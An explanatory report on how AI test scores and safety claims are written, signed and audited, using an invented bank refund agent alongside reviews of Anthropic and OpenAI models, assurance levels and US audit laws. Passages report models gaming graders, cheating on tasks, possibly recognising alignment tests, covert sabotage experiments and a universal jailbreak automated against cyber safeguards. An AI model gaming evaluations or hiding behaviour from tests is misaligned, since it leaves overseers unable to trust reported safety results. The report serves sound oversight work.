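Access to the developer also made a difference. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers settled its doubts while others raised new ones. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was much like Opus 4.5, which had been widely used without warning signs. After learning privately how the training had changed, and considering its own uncertain test results, METR decided that the older model's behaviour offered no strong assurance about the newer one.

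METR also learned that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. Anthropic revised its argument after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections.

### A disputed verdict on Claude Opus 4.8

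In its system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also rated the alignment risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A published critique of the card accepts that many of the results are good, but argues that the verdict is more confident than Anthropic's methods justify.

Part of the disagreement is about using a model's written reasoning as evidence. In about 0.1 percent of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined its internal activity in a sample of episodes, it found signs of attempts to game the grader in about 0.5 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the higher one includes cases Anthropic considers harmless, but the difference suggests that monitoring only the written reasoning misses some of this behaviour.

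The critique also questions the choice of judges. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored the successor on some tests. Models from the same family may miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges. Anthropic checked whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's, but a judge without favouritism could still miss what its successor misses. AISI and Andon Labs also tested the successor, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

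Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. The critique points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had discounted those two results.

The critique contains no new experiments and doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It relies on weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed. Nobody outside Anthropic could have raised these objections if it had published only a signed verdict of "very low", which is a good reason to prefer a long system card.

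### Four levels of assurance

METR spent about three weeks reviewing the Opus 4.6 argument, while some audits might take years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company provides. Higher levels require more access and time, and let auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | Example conclusion | What it can't detect |
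|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of the model over the internet with filters on or off, and some internal documents, typically for a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, safety cases and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
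| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and staff, with continuous monitoring, for several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, continuously | Several million dollars a year | The company keeps to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

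Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think auditors can already work at AAL-1, but that AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and AAL-4 appears infeasible.

The four example conclusions concern test results, procedures and compliance, even at the highest level. None states a level of risk or describes a system as safe. This may partly reflect the paper's choice of examples, since Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the higher levels to estimate the risk from the whole company. They also note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, but a reader could easily mistake a high assurance level for a high level of safety.

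METR's review of the Opus 4.6 argument would fall near AAL-1 on this scale because of its length and its reliance on Anthropic's answers, although the unredacted risk report is the sort of document auditors would examine at AAL-2. Some standards in other fields wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit.

The bank wouldn't buy an audit like this for its refund agent. The lowest estimate for the audit is $300,000, while wrongful refunds of $200 each would cost the bank less than $4,000 a year if it receives 2 million emails a year and the agent stays within its limit. The bank would do better to rely on an audit the developer has already paid for, if one exists, and spend its own money on testing how the agent handles refunds.

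### Developers and outsiders as signers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, including what was in the training data, which experiments failed and what went wrong during internal use. Anthropic, for example, knew about the problems with its sabotage experiment before METR did. A developer can draw on this knowledge in its own safety claim, but it also wants to sell the model and chooses what to disclose. An internal team, like the one that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, can find mistakes, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal reviewers too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by themselves.

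An outside body has less to gain than the developer from a favourable verdict, but it depends on the developer for access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Such an evaluator has no fee to lose by publishing an unfavourable verdict, but it might fear losing access to the next model.

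The developer may also control what the outsider publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and could have vetoed its publication. In the end, METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about the training. METR wants future agreements to limit developers to redactions.

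A veto can distort the public record even if the company never alters a review. If companies blocked critical reviews, readers would see only the favourable ones and think that outsiders usually agree with developers. Anthropic allowed METR to tell people that it was reviewing the risk report, so if Anthropic had then blocked the review, outsiders would at least have noticed that it was missing.

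Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and that people who move between auditors and developers should have to wait before working on the other side. They doubt that this will be enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that has caused repeated problems in other industries. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. However, few people have the technical knowledge an auditor needs, and many of them own shares in AI companies.

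The bank is best placed to sign the claim about refunds. It has the account records, sets the limits and can watch the agent at work. It also loses money on every wrongful refund, which gives it a reason to count them accurately. It has less reason to count honest customers who never got their money back, so an outsider should check that figure. The bank would still depend on the developer for facts about the model, such as changes in its training.

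### What Illinois and California ask of auditors

Two American states passed AI audit laws in 2026 that many people describe as safety laws. The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July. From 2028, it requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to hire an independent auditor every year.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must receive the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted ones, and the fee may not depend on the result.

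Compliance can make a developer safer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists some of the duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But much depends on the developer's own published framework for handling risk, and an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed it closely without deciding whether it was good enough.

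The press nevertheless described a test of safety. The Washington Examiner's headline was *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* went further, reporting that the law forces companies "to prove their most powerful systems are safe" before the public can use them. An annual compliance audit doesn't test whether models are safe or require proof of safety before release, so a company could pass it and then release an unsafe model the following month.

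California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September, requires a state agency to develop, by the start of 2028, a way of officially designating "independent verification organizations" (text from the legislation tracker GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks posed by an AI system, but the law defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law".

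According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill also counted assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as audits, but lawmakers dropped that part before passing the bill. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office still presented the law as a framework for assessing potential safety risks. That description fits the expertise the law requires of the organisations better than it fits the audits it defines. CIO Dive more accurately described the law as being about compliance, and reported that a companion bill creates a state registry of AI auditors.

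California's SB 813 makes the audits voluntary and states that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Neither state requires an auditor to sign a statement that a model is safe. An auditor would have to do separate work to offer that opinion.

### Should anyone sign yet?

Arguably, nobody can responsibly sign a safety claim about a frontier model today. METR was unsure whether Anthropic's tests of one model would have revealed hidden goals, and Apollo Research declined to assess that model. If auditors cannot reach AAL-3 or AAL-4, they cannot rule out determined deception by a company. Barnett and Thiergart would have evaluators claim only what their tests showed, unless developers can justify the assumptions behind a broader claim.

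There is also no good way to find out which signers deserve trust. CoSAI relies on reputation, which works badly for predictions of rare events. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would still be 99 percent, so the expert would almost certainly look right. The chance of ten such years in a row would be about 90 percent, and by then the model would be long obsolete.

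These arguments are strong against the claim "model H is safe" and against any claim that requires high assurance. They are weaker against narrow claims, such as the $200 limit per refund, which a programmer can confirm in the code. The bank's claim about wrongful refunds can also build or destroy a signer's reputation. At a million emails a month, a promise of fewer than 1 wrongful refund in 100,000 emails allows fewer than 10 a month, so 50 in one month would damage the signer's reputation if the bank detected them.

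The argument for signing is that a refusal leaves the decision to people who know less. Developers release their models anyway, and buyers then have to decide whether to use them. METR had an unredacted risk report and answers to more than two dozen questions. A bank has neither, so a list of findings alone would leave it with the hardest part of the work, which is judging whether the checks were enough. Agreed-upon procedures suit readers who can make that judgment themselves, and the bank's manager had not realised that one was needed.

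This is a good reason for experts to give their opinion, but not to overstate their certainty. A signed verdict can also make matters worse if readers stop checking for themselves. Edelman's findings on website seals suggest that a certificate with low standards can attract the companies that most need to look trustworthy.

If financial auditors can't get enough evidence and the gaps could seriously affect the result, they sign a disclaimer of opinion explaining why they have reached no conclusion. Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 did much the same, and METR's "Uncertain" did it for a single premise. Such statements are more useful than silence because readers learn which question is still open. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

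Experts with good access should therefore publish a limited conclusion together with their doubts, as METR did, or a disclaimer if the evidence doesn't support even that. For the bank's manager, "We could not determine how well the agent resists fraud" would be more useful than another signed score of zero, because it shows what the bank still has to check.

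## How should the two kinds of claim be written and checked?

The developer's record had no field for what the testers left out, so the bank's manager could not learn from it that nobody had tested refunds. A better form would have included that field, and the developer would have had to fill it in or leave it visibly empty. Researchers and companies have published several lists of what a report on a model test should contain. They didn't write these lists for signed records, but most of the items apply.

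### What a signed score must include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outsiders who test models, especially models that work as agents. The VERSIO-AI checklist, from *Frontier Lag*, has 13 items for academic papers that test a named model on a practical task. The table shows which details each one covers.

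| Detail | STREAM | OpenAI | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of testing | No | No | Yes |
| Threat model | Yes | For tests of safeguards | No |
| Active safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring method | Yes | For comparisons | No |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | No | No |
| Cost per success | No | Yes | No |
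| Checks for cheating and leaked answers | No | Yes | No |

The lists differ because their writers worried about different failures. Biology tests often have open-ended answers that somebody has to judge, so McCaslin and colleagues ask how many people graded each answer, what qualified them and how often they agreed. If another model did the grading, they ask for its name and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. OpenAI is more concerned about agents that run out of tokens or find a way to cheat. VERSIO-AI mostly covers how to identify the model, because the *Frontier Lag* audit found that many papers test outdated models.

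VERSIO-AI is also the least settled of the three. *Frontier Lag* proposes that journals reject any paper that omits the model version, the level of capability it claims to represent (such as the best available) or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. The checklist's separate specification instead calls for rejection if the version or evaluation date is missing, and the two rules have not been reconciled. A signed record should include all four details.

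It should also state the purpose of the test. OpenAI distinguishes three purposes that need different set-ups. To find out what a model can do, testers should give it the best tools and scaffold that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack under the threat model. The invented developer's 500 requests come closest to a test of safeguards, but the record includes no attempt to get past the filter. The result therefore supports only the claim that these requests drew no harmful answers when someone simply asked.

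For a test of capability, readers need to know whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. OpenAI cites an AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. It wants evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound. Where testers can repeat attempts, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success:

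cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

If a fraudulent email costs 50 cents to produce and 1 in 1,000 works, each success costs the fraudster $500, more than the $200 he can get from a refund. If the cost per email falls to 10 cents, each success costs $100 and the fraud becomes profitable, even though the agent's failure rate hasn't changed.

Testers must also disclose which successes they excluded. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers discounted the tasks on which the model had cheated.

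McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance.

### Hashes and missing runs

All three lists identify the model by name or version, and a signed record should add hashes. H should cover the tokenizer and settings as well as the weights. Other hashes should identify the test requests, scoring program, filter and system prompt. The hash of a secret test doesn't reveal the questions, but an auditor who receives them later can use it to check that nobody has replaced them.

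Hashes can't show that a developer left out a bad run. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.3 percent of requests. A run of 500 requests has about a 22 percent chance of producing no harmful answers (0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). A developer who makes five independent runs and signs the best one has about a 72 percent chance of a perfect score.

The remedy is for the developer to sign a plan before the test and put it in a public log or give it to an outside body. The plan would specify the test, the number of runs and what each possible score would mean. A reader who finds a plan without a result can then ask for the result. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether the thresholds were set before or after the test. In their invented sample text, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score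 would be only minor evidence for it and call for further testing. The developer could still rehearse the test privately, so a plan works best when an outsider keeps the questions secret until the test.

A record should name the untested conditions that a reader might assume were tested, though it cannot list everything that nobody tested. For the developer's record, these conditions include other languages, repeated attempts, tool use, and the model without its filter.

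Even a complete record doesn't settle whether a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge safety.

### What a safety claim needs besides

A safety-property attestation has to name the use, the threat model, the required safeguards and the accepted level of risk. Developers are often vague about the last of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the policies of 12 AI companies, all of which scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. If a company states its limit explicitly, outsiders can at least notice when the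 company relaxes it.

The record also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Each premise should either cite a measurement or be labeled "assumption". McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion and to describe notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. Both would be useful here. A signer who can't name any result that would have changed the conclusion probably didn't base it on the tests.

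Known counter-evidence belongs in the same record as the claim. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it understood that a high score might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. A safety claim that cited only the correct answers would omit a good reason for doubt.

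A safety claim also needs an expiry date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that better scaffolds and new attacks can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how much a model's performance will improve with better elicitation over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the weights. The signer could use this forecast to choose the date.

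Some events should void the claim before it expires, including any change to a required safeguard, the discovery of a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and a rate of harm above the accepted level. The record should list who watches for these events and where readers can check whether the signer has withdrawn the claim.

### Two records or one

The safety claim should be a separate record that cites each measurement by its hash. A safety claim can lapse while the score it cites stays correct. If both were in one signed record, the signer would then have to withdraw both or leave an invalid safety claim in circulation.

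The signers may differ too, as they would for the bank's agent. A hospital could cite the same measurement in a different safety claim with its own threat model. Separate records also make software less likely to confuse the two claims, because a rule that requires a safety claim can reject a file that contains only a score.

There are good arguments for a combined record. McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the report itself, even if a benchmark's original paper contains the missing details, because they don't want important facts to "slip through the cracks". CoSAI prefers one signed manifest for all of a model's files, partly because customers would otherwise have to fetch and verify many signatures. If the bank's manager receives only the safety claim, she can't work out from a hash of the measurement what the testers did.

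Signers can meet most of these concerns by delivering the records together and repeating the main test conditions in the safety claim. A developer that runs the tests and draws the conclusion itself can also put both in one document, as long as it signs the score and the conclusion separately. Separating the two doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because a developer can still cite an irrelevant test by its correct hash, and only a person who reads the argument will notice.

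### How existing formats treat the two claims

CycloneDX is a format for describing software and its components, from the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation. Its *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* defines a claim as a target and a statement about it. The claim refers to evidence, such as a test result, and includes the reasoning that connects the two. It can also list counter-evidence and have its own signature. AI claims need a similar separation, with the measurement recorded as evidence for the safety claim.

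One of the guide's examples shows why the reasoning matters. The requirement is that all developers receive security training, and the claim is that they have taken a course and passed the final test. According to the reasoning, the evidence shows that 70 percent of them have been trained this year. A valid signature wouldn't fix this, but anyone who reads the reasoning can see that the evidence falls short.

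A writer can still mix test scores with safety claims. CycloneDX declarations describe conformance to standards, including standards that organisations create themselves. A developer could write a standard called "AI safety" whose only requirement is fewer than five harmful answers. An example record from CycloneDX gives a conformance score of 0.8 and a separate confidence score of 1, each with a written rationale. Separating how well a product meets a requirement from how sure the assessor is helps, but a hurried reader might take 0.8 for an 80 percent chance that the product is safe.

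SPDX, a similar format from the Linux Foundation, separates the claims less clearly. SPDX's *AI* describes a profile for documenting "AI software packages (i.e. systems)". The profile also covers models, but a risk level for a model means something different from one for the bank's whole agent. An outside analysis, nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, lists the properties of such a package, including a test metric, a decision threshold, the domain and a safety risk assessment, all optional. A developer could give a risk level without any metric, or list the two together even though they are unrelated. A package can hold only one risk level, even if the model has several uses.

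According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment*, the risk field contains the result of a general assessment of the AI system under a European Union method for product safety, whose categories differ from those of the AI Act. The field's name doesn't convey this, so a reader could easily mistake the level for an AI Act category. A refund agent might also count as low-risk under a product safety method, because it is unlikely to injure anyone, and still lose the bank a lot of money.

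The open framework in-toto puts any claim about software into the same wrapper, which contains the hashes of the things the claim is about, a label for the type of claim, and the claim itself. Developers could define one type for measurements and another for safety claims, and a program could tell them apart by the label. But whoever defines a type decides what it means, so a careless definition could still cover both, as CoSAI's broad category of property claims does.

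### The running example as two records

Here is the invented developer's record in the fuller form. BLANK marks information that the original lacked.

| Field | Measurement record |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash H, covering the weights only. BLANK: hashes of the tokenizer and settings |
| Test | 500 harmful requests in English. BLANK: hash of the requests, and how the developer chose them |
| Configuration | One attempt per request, no tools, output filter on. BLANK: filter version, system prompt and token limit |
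| Elicitation | BLANK: any attempt to get past the refusals or the filter |
| Scoring | BLANK: who or what decided whether an answer was harmful |
| Result | 0 harmful answers. BLANK: how many the filter blocked |
| Uncertainty | At most 0.6 percent harmful answers to similar requests, if the 500 were independent and random. BLANK: evidence for that |
| Other runs | BLANK: the number of runs left out |
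| Not tested | Refunds, other languages, tools, repeated attempts, the model without its filter |
| Signer and date | The developer, 1 June 2026 |

The safety claim, equally invented, covers the bank's whole system.

| Field | Safety record |
|---|---|
| System | Model H, the developer's filter, and the bank's prompt, tools and account records. BLANK: hashes of everything except the weights |
| Use | Reading customers' emails and issuing refunds |
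| Threat model | Outsiders can send any email but cannot get into the bank's computers. BLANK: their number of attempts and budget |
| Required safeguards | The filter and a limit of $200 per refund. BLANK: a daily limit per customer |
| Accepted risk | Fewer than 1 wrongful refund per 100,000 emails. BLANK: who accepted this |
| Evidence | The measurement record, cited by hash. BLANK: any test of refunds |
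| Argument | BLANK |
| Counter-evidence | Account records don't show a refund until the next morning, so the agent can pay it repeatedly |
| Expiry | BLANK |
| Void if | The weights, filter, prompt, tools or refund limit change, or someone finds a trick that works reliably |
| Signer | BLANK |

The developer could fill most of the blanks in the measurement record from its own files in an afternoon. Nobody should sign the safety record yet, because its blanks need new tests and decisions, and the counter-evidence would defeat the claim even if they were all filled.

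### The bank's checks

The bank can work through the records in this order.

1. **Signature.** The bank verifies the signature on the measurement record. This succeeds. CoSAI recommends verifying a model's signature after the download and again just before loading the model, since somebody could alter the files in between.
2. **Signer.** The bank decides which claims it will accept from the developer. It might trust the developer to count harmful answers but not to judge refunds at a bank it has never seen.
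3. **Hash and configuration.** The weights match H, but the configuration doesn't match. The bank hasn't received the filter, and its agent uses tools. An automated check should therefore report "authentic record, different configuration" instead of "PASS".
4. **Threat model and use.** None of the 500 requests was about refunds, so the score says almost nothing about fraudsters, even if the bank obtains the filter.
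5. **Missing premises.** The bank sends the blanks to the developer and asks first how many answers the filter blocked and how many runs the developer left out. If the developer won't answer, the bank should narrow its own claim so that it doesn't depend on the missing information.
6. **Its own tests.** CoSAI leaves the customer responsible for the system that contains the model, so the bank has to produce the evidence about refunds itself.

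Before testing, the bank should fix the known fault by adding a daily limit per customer in ordinary code. It could then let the agent read live emails without paying anyone, while employees decide every refund as before. At a million emails a month, reaching the 300,000 the bank needs would take about nine days. Staff would need to recheck only the cases where the agent disagreed with the employee. As in a test on stored emails, fraudsters couldn't adapt to the agent, so the bank would also need skilled people to attack it.

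The agent could start paying refunds with a total limit of $2,000 a day, also enforced in code. A fraudster with a perfect trick could then take no more than that, although he might use up the limit and make honest customers wait. The bank could sign a more modest safety claim, that the agent's wrongful refunds will cost no more than $2,000 a day. A programmer could confirm this in the code, as with the $200 limit.

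### Disclosure that helps attackers

Such detailed records would sometimes help criminals or give away trade secrets, and developers may object to them for that reason. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and used Codex to build a program that applied it to one malicious request after another. If AISI published that program, others could use it. Knowing that the attack succeeded and how much work it took would help a criminal far less, and would be very useful to a buyer.

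McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold dangerous or proprietary details if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that confirms the relevant facts in the report. They also accept heavily redacted sample questions, as long as readers can still tell how difficult the task is. OpenAI also allows omissions from its list for security and confidentiality reasons, but doesn't require an outside party to confirm what a report omits.

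The developer could also put the sensitive details in a restricted annex and publish the annex's hash in the signed record. An auditor who receives the annex can check the hash, so the developer can't quietly rewrite the annex later or show different versions to different auditors. The developer should add a long random number to the annex before hashing it. Otherwise, if those details are short, an outsider could hash every likely version of the annex until one matched.

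This is only a partial answer, because the hash doesn't show that the annex is accurate or that the developer had a good reason to hide it. Everyone without access still has to trust the auditor. Most of the blanks in the example don't need to be secret, since a fraudster gains little from learning how many test runs the developer made or whether a person or a program graded the answers.

### Records that nobody reads

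The other objection is that busy people won't read a long record, which is probably true of the bank's managers. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden with a three-page template, and found when writing their own examples that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. This brevity makes a report easier to write, but a manager may not read even three pages.

A short summary could help. *Frontier Lag* estimates that its three core details would take about 500 characters, or roughly two sentences, but doesn't test how such a summary affects readers. Readers might draw unsupported conclusions from it, as participants did from the padlock in the browser survey and from the labels in the study of AI-generated images.

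A test summary should therefore put the missing evidence next to the result. For Model H, it could read: "Model H gave no harmful answers to 500 harmful English requests, asked once each behind an output filter. Nobody tested refunds, tools, repeated attempts or the model without the filter." This is under 200 characters, so an automated check could display it in place of a green tick.

The bank could easily test whether this works. It could show some managers "PASS", others the two sentences and others the full record, then ask each whether the agent may start issuing refunds.
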